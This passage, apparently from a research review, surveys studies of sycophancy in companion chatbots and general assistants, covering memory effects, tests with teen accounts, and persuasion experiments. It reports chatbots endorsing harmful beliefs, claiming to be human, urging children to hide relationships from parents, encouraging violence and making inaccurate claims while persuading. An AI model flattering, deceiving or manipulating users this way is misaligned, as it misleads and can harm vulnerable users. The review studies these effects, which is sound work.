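Replika almost never expressed disapproval. The emotion classifier found mostly curiosity (39.8% of replies) and caring (20.7%), and Juneja and Lomidze describe disapproval and disappointment as "nearly absent". When they repeated the test with two ordinary romantic characters on Character.AI, disapproval and disappointment each appeared in less than 1% of replies. Replika refused something or set a limit in only 23 replies (1.4%) and changed the subject in another 3.3%, while 90.9% counted as "supportive reinforcement and mirroring".

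The 90.9% includes any reply that shows empathy, such as "That sounds really hard", so it is not a rate of agreement. The labelling is also less reliable than it looks. GPT-5 matched a human's labels in 84% of a sample of 100, but a program that labelled every reply as supportive might have done about as well.

"Mirroring" also means something different here than in the Reddit study. The personas expressed approval, desire and confusion, and Replika mostly answered with curiosity, responding kindly to their moods rather than matching them.

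The incel persona comes closest to a test of opinions, because he has an ideology as well as a problem. GPT-5 identified a harmful belief in 126 of his messages, for instance that women by nature leave men like him behind. Replika answered 119 of these messages supportively and rejected two. It objected to his conduct much more often, pushing back against 13 of his 37 hostile messages and 7 of the 12 in which he planned or requested something dangerous. In one role-play, he told a frightened partner to stop pretending, and Replika replied that it was scared and didn't want this.

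So Replika rarely contradicted the man's beliefs, which is weaker than endorsing them. GPT-5 classified only about ten of the 119 supportive replies as harmful. In one of the milder harmful replies, Replika told him that he seemed to have found "a sense of certainty" in his theory, which appeared to explain everything that had happened to him. This comes close to perspective sycophancy, since Replika describes his life in terms of his theory without quite saying that the theory is true. In another reply, it agreed with him outright, saying that women never stop to consider how their choices affect "guys like you".

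Across all the personas, GPT-5 rated 34.6% of Character.AI's supportive replies to harmful beliefs as harmful, compared with 13.8% of Replika's. Two companions that both avoid disapproval can therefore differ a good deal in how far they go along with a user's beliefs.

However, no persona held the opposite view. A feminist persona could have shown whether Replika agrees with any view or just avoids arguing. The researchers also chose scenarios in which supporting the user is dangerous, so their results are weak evidence of how Replika would respond to a user's views on taxes or school uniforms.

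### Two weeks of student chats

Companions usually keep some record of the user, which could make them more agreeable over time. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with general assistants in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini instead of their usual one for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics including coursework, cooking, travel and stress.

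To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that all ten posters had. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student could plausibly have told them, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?". A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o labeled the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

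Five models from 2025 answered the questions first with no information about the user, then with a student's whole conversation history, and then with a summary of the user that a model extracted from that history. This summary, called a memory profile, came with an instruction to personalise the answer.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no user information | Change with the full history (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
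|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile raised Gemini's rate from under a third to roughly three-quarters. GPT 4.1 Mini's rate rose less, but it started at 73% and had little room to rise.

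Oddly, a short profile had a larger effect than the full history it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because only the profile came with an instruction to personalise. If they are right, the operator's wording matters more than how much information the chatbot has about the user. Companies that sell companions write such instructions themselves and could presumably tone them down.

Some of the increase in sycophancy had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers replaced the student's history with unrelated machine-written conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because the researchers had to discard many of the long histories that made it produce gibberish. Perhaps a long conversation of any kind makes these models less critical. How well a model understood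 a student's personality also made no significant difference.

A model can take in a user's history without becoming more flattering, as GPT 5.1 did. But it still judged the user not to be at fault in 41% of the cases in which Reddit readers had blamed the user. Jain and colleagues did not test whether this kind of agreement changes what people think of themselves, which would require experiments.

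### When the model can guess the user's politics

The same study measured perspective sycophancy, the kind most directly related to values. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as abortion, immigration and taxes. For each topic, students saw one answer written with their history and one without it, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their political views.

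The history alone made no significant difference to the ratings, but it mattered when it let the model work out the student's politics. The researchers asked each model to guess them, and the students rated the guesses from very inaccurate (-2) to very accurate (+2). A model that declined to guess got 0. For each additional point of accuracy, Claude's answers were 0.20 points closer to the student's views, and GPT 4.1 Mini's were 0.12 points closer.

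Suppose one student has talked to Claude only about statistics homework, and Claude can't tell how she votes. Another has complained about a politician and asked for help with a letter to a newspaper, and Claude guesses his views very accurately. On these estimates, Claude's personalised answers to him would be about 0.4 points closer to his views than if it had no idea what he thought. Its answers to her wouldn't change reliably in either direction.

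This makes sense because the two kinds of sycophancy require different amounts of information about the user. Almost everyone likes to hear that a quarrel was someone else's fault, so a model can give that answer to a stranger. To slant an explanation of tax policy towards a user's views, it needs information about which way the user leans.

The finding is plausible but not especially solid. Half a point on a four-point scale is a modest shift, and only 38 people took part. The students whose politics the models guessed well may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their ratings. The regression, as Jain and colleagues write it, has no term for how those students rated the answers written without their history. If students who rated the model's guesses generously also rated its answers generously, that would explain part of the effect.

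*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found a similar pattern in ChatGPT. Researchers used its memory and custom instructions to give it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on unrelated topics. ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it inferred. Without such statements, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users. A conservative user therefore gets answers that lean left until ChatGPT can infer her politics and begins to mirror her views.

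This probably means that companions will flatter children before they mirror their political views, if they ever do. Even the adult students' chats revealed their personalities more readily than their politics. A twelve-year-old who talks about friends and football gives a companion plenty to praise but few clues about political views, and a child who has no view yet will get the companion's default answer.

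### Memory that gets in the way

Commercial memory systems store facts about the user and retrieve those that look relevant to each new message, rather than giving the model the whole history. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wrote 1,700 test items to find out when this goes wrong, basing them on 20 users from an existing collection of long dialogues. They tested six models, each without memory and with four different memory systems.

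The models' overall scores were between 26.2% and 61.1% lower with memory than without it. This drop doesn't show an equally large rise in sycophancy, because just over half of the items test whether the model keeps bringing up the same facts about the user. Others test whether it brings those facts into unrelated questions, such as mentioning a user's guitar when she asks about volcanoes.

A hundred of the items concern values. Each presents a moral or social dilemma in which the user takes an exaggerated position, and a model scores low if it sides with the user regardless of the circumstances. GPT-4o-mini scored 83 out of 100 without memory and between 43 and 51 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 88 to between 56 and 67, and Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, fell from 94 to between 50 and 60.

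Hu and colleagues traced the problem partly to what the models attend to. When a memory system added stored facts to a prompt, the models gave them more than twice as much weight per word as the user's question. The systems also tended to retrieve something even when nothing stored was relevant. The more elaborate systems, which build a profile of the user's character, generally did worse than one that only looks up old passages.

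The researchers tried filtering or compressing the memories, which helped a little but often made the chatbot worse at using what it was supposed to remember. Companies that sell companions would probably be reluctant to accept that tradeoff, since remembering the user is a large part of their product.

These results are less realistic than those from the students' chats because a language model wrote the questions to invite agreement, another scored the answers, and no real user was involved. But they suggest that memory makes models side with the user in moral disputes as well as personal ones. They also fit the inference condition, because a stored profile gives the model information about what the user is like before she says anything.

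### Accounts posing as teenagers

All the memory tests used adults or invented users. Several groups have tested companions using accounts set up as minors, but they mostly checked for dangerous responses. In a study described by Stanford (2025), investigators posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. They easily got the companions to talk about sex, self-harm, violence and drug use, and to produce racial stereotypes. Of these responses, the stereotypes come closest to opinions, but companions that produce them on request may only be following the user's instructions.

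For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), researchers from the American parents' group ParentsTogether Action talked to Character.AI's characters through children's accounts. They logged 173 instances of what the group calls emotional manipulation and addiction. Some characters insisted they were human and cast doubt on trusted adults who said otherwise. Others told the child to hide a romantic relationship from her parents.

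This may not be mirroring. If a boy complains about his mother and the character agrees that she is unfair, it is echoing him, but if it tells him not to trust her when he hasn't complained, it has introduced the idea. It might then do the same with a child who gets on well with his parents. A count of incidents can't separate these cases because it leaves out what the child had said before.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN ran a larger test in 2026 with accounts for two 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland. They tried ten chatbots, including Replika and Character.AI, in 18 scenarios that led towards violent attacks, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*. Eight of the ten helped, and Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases, as IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports. This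 encouragement goes beyond compliance and looks like amplification. But the test only shows what happens to the few teenagers who are already heading for violence.

Testers who look for failures can show that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary teenagers encounter it. They also seldom repeat the conversation from an adult's account, so it is unclear whether the companion treated the tester differently for posing as a child.

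*SAFE-Teen* (2026) has a better design for that purpose. It generated 32,555 simulated teenage conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half, a system prompt told the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and instructed it to put the teenager's safety first, avoid romantic role-play and discourage emotional dependence. The scenarios and simulated teenagers were the same in both halves, so any difference should come from the prompt. The conversations are about mental health, but the same method would work for opinions if the simulated teenager defended a phone ban in one conversation and attacked it in the next.

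Knowing a user's age may not change a companion's behaviour much. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, some users say that disclosing their age did not prevent sexualised conversations. These accounts are users' recollections and do not include the chats themselves.

### Minors' own chats

No published study appears to have measured how often companions agree with minors' opinions in the minors' own conversations. None seems to have followed a child's chats for long enough to see whether agreement grows as the companion learns more about the child. The evidence that companions echo children's opinions is therefore indirect, and comes from adults' chats with general assistants, invented users' chats with companions, and screenshots from people of unknown age.

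*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) comes closest to such a study. The researchers showed parents and experts snippets of real conversations between young people and AI companions, and asked how they would distinguish safe from harmful ones. The answers depended on factors such as the young person's age and maturity, the character's age and what the young person was trying to do. Participants suggested several safeguards, including cards disclosing each character's age, values and likely behaviour. So some adults already expect characters to have their own values, though nobody counted how often these prevailed over the user's.

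Even with a small collection of such conversations, coders could mark each place where the young person states a view and record whether the character endorses it, reasons from within it, stays neutral or objects. A small group of volunteers wouldn't be enough to estimate a rate for teenagers in general, and they would probably hold back their most embarrassing chats, but the count would at least show whether opinions come up often enough to matter. They may not, since *What Parents Can See* (2026) cites surveys which found that teenagers use companions mainly for role-play, socialising and talking about feelings.

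That study compared what parents and teenagers write about companions on Reddit and found that sexual interaction dominates the parents' accounts. The researchers argue that the two groups' accounts differ because parents describe what they can see. A sexual message on a child's phone is hard to miss, but parents have much less to notice when a companion agrees for months with a boy's contempt for his classmates. Parents' complaints are therefore a poor guide to how often such agreement occurs.

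## Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Researchers can learn from chat logs how often a chatbot agrees with people, but they need experiments to find out whether the agreement changes anyone. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, nearly all with American adults and general assistants. Chatbots instructed to agree made people slightly more extreme about politics and much surer that they were in the right in a quarrel. Ordinary chatbots also tend to favour the user's view, but they did not make people more extreme in the political experiments, and in a large experiment on economic and moral choices they brought people's positions closer together.

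### Talking about gun control

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes how they worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and the researchers randomly gave each of them one of four versions:

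- a chatbot with no special instructions, which discussed gun control
- a chatbot with instructions to affirm the participant's view of gun control
- a chatbot with instructions to question that view and present others
- a chatbot that talked about owning dogs and cats, for comparison

Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The last experiment had 1,183 people and used Claude and Gemini as well as GPT-5.

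*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot raised the extremity of people's views by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the conversation about pets. These shifts are small, but each followed a single brief chat. The chatbot with no instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

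Sources disagree about how the challenging chatbot affected people. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that people enjoyed it less and were less interested in using it again, but did not become less extreme. Rathje and colleagues, who are the better source, write in their abstract that it reduced both extremity and certainty. The effect may have varied between experiments, since Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), summarising the same results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, write that the agreeable and challenging chatbots "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

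The samples were fairly balanced between Democrats and Republicans, so a rise in extremity generally means the two sides moved apart, as they would under amplification. The challenging chatbot brought them closer together. This effect wasn't value steering, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed and nobody had chosen which views participants should end up with.

The last experiment separated facts from validation. Some versions of the chatbot gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated it or objected to it. When the chatbot gave facts, people who talked to the agreeable version ended up with more extreme views than those who talked to the challenging one. The researchers found no such difference when the chatbot gave no facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

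Much of what companions offer is comfort and praise. If these results carry over to companions, one that tells a boy he is clever and right may make him like it without changing his politics, but one that keeps giving him reasons for his view may harden that view. The results also suggest that an operator could easily steer users by praising them while choosing facts that favour its own position. This is a guess, because none of the versions combined praise with facts from the other side. But people saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, which suggests that they don't look for a slant in a chatbot that is nice to them.

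The paper does not seem to have passed peer review yet. Hedrih noted in January 2026 that it was still a preprint, and a later study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), cites the preprint.

### Quarrels with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed paper *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* in *Science*. They first gave 11 models 11,587 messages from users. Some were ordinary requests for advice, some were Reddit posts by people other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and the rest mentioned harmful acts such as faking a supervisor's signature. Another language model labelled whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned.

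The widely quoted result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 higher. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed 51% and humans 0%, so a relative increase can't be calculated. On the harmful acts, the models endorsed 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. If this reading is right, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions that people asked for advice on, more than twice the human rate.

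Two features of the method make the models look more sycophantic than they may seem in everyday use. First, the human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked posts that readers had condemned. Second, for the other two sets of messages, they counted only replies that clearly took a side. Those replies usually took the user's side, but a typical model clearly took a side on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice (29%).

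Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,405 people, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which Reddit readers had blamed them, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the other, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference affirmation made, on scales from 1 to 7.

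| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | -1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | -1.03 (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | -0.49 (10%) |

Repairing the relationship included apologising or changing one's behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been affirmed. The effects were smaller in the more realistic case, where people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about them.

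The replies influenced people's judgments just as much whether or not the style was warm, and whether people thought a human or an AI had written them, although people trusted a reply more if they thought it came from a human. This is mildly reassuring about companions, since it suggests that a friendly tone doesn't by itself make agreement more persuasive. But one warm paragraph from a stranger is a poor test of the influence of months with a character that a child has chosen and named.

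Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from criticism, since people who are told they behaved badly will probably feel less in the right than before. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a side experiment with 1,099 people that compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, the agreeable chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The outcomes differ from those in the *Science* paper, but the result suggests that simply affirming a user's view has a weaker effect than the table indicates.

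These experiments concern self-image more than opinion, but they also involve one value, the readiness to admit fault. Suppose two sisters quarrel and each complains to her own companion. Each becomes surer that she was right, so they disagree more about who was to blame. But both also become less willing to apologise. A researcher could mistake this shared change for steering, although nobody set out to discourage apologies.

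### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also studied the effects of using an agreeable chatbot repeatedly. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. The agreeable chatbot actively supported the user's views, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

In the earlier studies, participants said they wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from friends and family than from AI, yet the agreeable chatbot provided more of both than the neutral one did. After one conversation with the agreeable chatbot, people expected it to take slightly more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

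In the three-week study, 1,364 people were split between four conditions. Three groups talked to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day about topics such as relationships and personal habits, and the fourth used no chatbot. At the end, people with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. This difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. People with the agreeable chatbot did not spend less time with others, but they had become nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask those close to them.

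The drop in satisfaction seems to depend on comparison, as friends may seem worse at listening next to an agreeable chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI. With the agreeable chatbot, this gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

Several expected effects did not appear. The agreeable chatbot left people more certain of their perspectives than the challenging one did, but no more certain than the neutral one. It didn't reduce their intellectual humility or make them rate themselves further above the average person, although agreeable chatbots had raised such self-ratings in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Three weeks of agreement therefore had a clearer effect on how people felt about their relationships than on how they judged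 themselves.

The chatbots in this study had no memory of earlier conversations. Commercial companions do remember their users, and since memory tends to make models more sycophantic, the study may understate their effects. The study also didn't track political opinions, so its relevance to values is indirect. Parents and friends are the people most likely to contradict a companion, and a child who finds them less satisfying may listen to them less.

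### How a careful reasoner becomes overconfident

People can grow more confident after talking to an agreeable chatbot without being vain or lazy. Two papers from February 2026 explain why, using an imaginary Bayesian reasoner who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Her only mistake is to assume that her views don't affect which evidence the chatbot presents.

Take a girl who is unsure whether phone bans help pupils concentrate and puts the chance at 50%. She tells a chatbot that she suspects they don't, and it replies with a report about a school where a ban made no difference. She believes that a randomly chosen report would look like this with probability 0.6 if bans don't work and 0.4 if they do. Bayes' rule then gives:

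probability that bans don't work = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

Each further report of the same kind multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She is 88% sure after five reports, 98% sure after ten, and over 99% sure after twelve. Her arithmetic is correct. But if the chatbot would have produced such a report whether or not bans work, inventing one if it had to, each report is equally likely either way. Each should then multiply the odds by 1, leaving her at 50%.

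A chatbot that never invents anything can also mislead her. Suppose bans do work, and for each reply the chatbot draws two genuine reports at random and shows her the one that better supports her claim that they don't. Each report has a 0.4 chance of supporting her, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Over ten replies she sees about six reports for her claim and four against, and ends up 69% confident that bans don't work. If the chatbot had picked reports at random, she would have seen about four for and six against, and ended up 31% confident.

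The likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4 come from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The simulated user started undecided and in each round voiced one of two opinions at random, with odds that matched her current belief. When the chatbot always validated her and could make things up, she became at least 99% sure of the false answer in about half of the conversations. Which answer she came to believe depended on the opinion she voiced first.

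In this model, an echoing companion can steer even undecided children. If a child makes a passing remark, the chatbot supports it, which makes the child more likely to say the same thing again.

Chandra and colleagues tried limiting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user that it might be sycophantic. Each remedy lowered the rate of false certainty, but neither eliminated it. A warned user did worse with a moderately sycophantic chatbot than with an extremely sycophantic one, because constant agreement is easier to notice. The bias was even harder for the user to detect when the chatbot also stuck to true statements.

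Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result about averages. Write p(h) for the share of belief in a hypothesis h. Each person voices a hypothesis drawn from her beliefs, and the chatbot generates evidence d that fits it. Evidence d then turns up with probability p(d), the sum of p(d|h) × p(h) over all hypotheses. This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel:

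average new belief in h = sum over d of p(d) × [p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h)

The average belief therefore does not change, even though each person becomes more certain, as expected from amplification. A year group of undecided pupils would end up evenly split between two confident camps.

Batista and Griffiths also tested the idea on 557 adults with a guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot then gave them more examples. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Other participants got random even numbers, an ordinary GPT-5.1, or a version told to be enthusiastic about their ideas.

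Only 5.9% of participants who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who were given random even numbers. Confidence still rose by 5.4 points out of 100 in the ordinary chatbot group, while it fell by 56.8 points in the random-number group. The fall is a little uncertain because 16% of the random-number group gave no final rating. The game is also very different from politics. Participants had no reason to care about the rule, and the chatbot's examples were their only evidence because they had no friend, teacher or newspaper to consult.

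### Ordinary chatbots that moderate views

In spring 2026, news reports began to describe chatbots as a moderating influence on politics. The reports drew on Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which called chatbots "depolarising and technocratising". He found that every chatbot he tested nudged simulated users away from the most extreme positions. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, each chatbot discussed 61 topics from an American election survey with these users. The analysis did not test whether chatbots change real people's opinions, and UnHerd (2026) called the method questionable "at best".

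The analysis is still a useful measure of which way chatbots push users. GPT, Gemini and China's DeepSeek pushed towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right. This held on average even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics. If real people responded the same way, users from both extremes would drift towards whatever position their chatbot pushes towards, as they would under value steering. A parent who is glad that a chatbot moderates her son's opinions therefore has reason to check which position it treats as moderate.

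The best evidence from real people comes from an experiment by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much of a competition prize to redistribute, and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2).

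The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it agreed with users more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. When the tasks were analyzed individually, ten showed significant convergence and only one showed the reverse. Moral decisions did not differ significantly from the others. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

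A version of the chatbot instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning produced less convergence, but it did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that people learn more from considerations they hadn't thought of. Suppose a woman is inclined to share most of her money and has three reasons for doing so. The chatbot gives her five reasons for sharing, including her own three, and three against, which is close to the average balance in the experiment. She learns two new reasons for sharing and three new ones against, so she may well share less, even though most of the reasons she read favoured sharing. In tasks with a correct answer, people also became more accurate after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

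The results on politics and on decisions conflict less than they seem to. Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots made people more extreme when they were instructed to agree and supplied one-sided facts. Without such instructions, GPT did not make people significantly more extreme. The topics also differ. Most American adults have heard the main arguments about guns many times, so a balanced chatbot can tell them little that is new, but hardly anyone has firm views on how to divide a stranger's prize money. The studies of quarrels also compared affirmation with criticism, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot.

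The guessing game is harder to reconcile with the other findings, because an ordinary chatbot misled people in it. The difference is probably that the chatbot gave them examples that fitted their guess and no arguments against it. People who ask chatbots about politics usually get more than supporting examples. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a British study, found that talking to AI increased belief in true political information and reduced belief in misinformation as much as searching the internet did.

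In the decision experiment, confidence rose by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations even as choices converged. Some of that extra confidence was justified on tasks with correct answers, because people also became more accurate. There is no such check for questions of value, where a chatbot could moderate a person's position while amplifying their confidence in it.

### What disagreement costs

Most of the experiments suggest that disagreement puts users off, and that a company would therefore lose business by steering them. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over challenging ones. In the *Science* experiments, people rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, and were about 13% more inclined to come back for advice. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to go on talking to the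 agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. They usually explained that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

However, users don't always prefer a more agreeable chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants enjoyed the extra-sycophantic version less than the ordinary one, which raised quite a few points against the user's leaning. Participants also considered the extra-sycophantic version less useful and were slightly less willing to use it again, though the difference in willingness was only marginally significant. Users appear to dislike open opposition but also tire of constant encouragement. A companion could probably include a fair amount of contrary material without becoming less popular, particularly if it stayed friendly.

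These experiments measured stated intentions or choices within a single session. They show more about the link between agreement and return visits than the companies' own reports do, because the researchers deliberately varied how much the chatbot agreed. But they didn't measure how many people were still using each chatbot a month later, and the participants were trying out an assistant for a study rather than talking to a companion they had grown fond of.

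The experiments also tested fairly extreme agreement and disagreement. A chatbot instructed to challenge every view is more tiresome than one that agrees with the user on nearly everything but disagrees on one subject. Chatbots instructed to persuade people of a particular position are a separate case and have been tested in other experiments.

### From adults to adolescents

None of these experiments was about minors. Participants averaged 38 years old in the *Science* experiments and 43 in the decision experiment, and ranged from 18 to 82 in the guessing game. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to expose children to chatbots expected to make them more extreme or less willing to apologise.

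The explanation for overconfidence should also apply to young people. It requires only that a person treats a chatbot's replies as evidence without allowing for how the chatbot chose them. A 13-year-old can make that mistake as easily as an adult, and may be less likely to suspect flattery. Chandra and colleagues also point to research on a similar pattern between people, "co-rumination", in which adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and both become more anxious and depressed.

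The effects could be larger or smaller in adolescents than in adults. Five one-sided facts about immigration will sway an adolescent who knows only three facts about it more than an adult who knows fifty. For the same reason, the adolescent may learn more from the counterarguments that an ordinary chatbot includes. Which effect is larger probably depends on the chatbot, so we can't infer it from an average across adults. The finding about friendships may be the riskiest to apply to adolescents. The adults who talked to an agreeable chatbot for three weeks already had partners and old friends, while a 12-year-old is still learning how much misunderstanding to put up with in a friend.

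Extremity is a sensible outcome to measure in adults who already support or oppose gun control, but a child who starts in the middle of the scale becomes more extreme whichever way she moves. A rise in extremity among children could therefore come from a companion that strengthened their own first guesses or from one that pushed them all to the same side. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to record what each adolescent said before the chatbot replied and which way each one moved.

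## Experiments with chatbots given a slant

Researchers can turn a general-purpose chatbot into an advocate by adding a few sentences to its instructions. They have tried this on tens of thousands of adults, and the chatbots moved people from both sides of a question towards whatever position the researchers had picked. Some chatbots argued openly, while others had a slant that the researchers did not mention to participants. None of the experiments used companion chatbots or included children.

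### Instructions to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They report 76,977 participants, but this is the number of responses. They say these came from 42,357 UK adults, many of whom took part more than once.

Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for up to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. One of the 707 stances was that Britain should let the police use live facial recognition in public. The model had instructions to persuade the participant to agree with the stance. People in the comparison group talked to a model about a harmless topic, such as cats, dogs or phones.

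On average, the persuasive conversations moved people 9.4 points further towards the stance than the harmless ones did. People who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points, so the others must have moved less than 9.4. For example, if a man who starts at 30 on facial recognition moves 15 points and a woman who starts at 70 moves 4, they end up at 45 and 74. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 29 and their average rises by 9.5, as one would expect from steering.

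Chatbots told to agree with users had a weaker effect. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, they made people's views more extreme by less than three percentage points. The comparison is rough because the countries, topics and questions differ, and because people who already hold a view have less room to move further towards it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions to see what made them persuasive. In the table, post-training means any training after a model has learnt to predict text.

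| What changed | Effect without the change (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be as persuasive as possible | 8.3 | +2.3 |
| A reward model for persuasion, added to open models | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| A reward model for persuasion, added to commercial models | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o with different post-training by OpenAI | 8.6 | +3.5 |
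| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training (projected) | 10.6 | +1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | +0.4 |

The reward model for persuasion chose among candidate replies, as Chai's did, but Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far the user's opinion would move. Using the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which made Llama at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

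A company that already selects replies for retention could therefore select them for persuasion by changing what the scores predict. Getting the data would be harder, because the company would have to ask users for their opinions before and after conversations.

Facts persuaded people better than stories or appeals to their moral values. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions the researchers tried, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was strong (0.77) but very uncertain, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

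When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more claims, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made slightly more false claims but did not seem to persuade people any better. An operator can probably steer users with true claims alone, if enough of them support the operator's position.

Information about the participant increased persuasion by less than half a point, even when it included the person's age, party and reasons for their view. Although a chatbot needs a user's opinions before it can echo them, it can apparently persuade by making nearly the same case to everyone. A seller therefore wouldn't need months of a child's confidences before starting to steer her.

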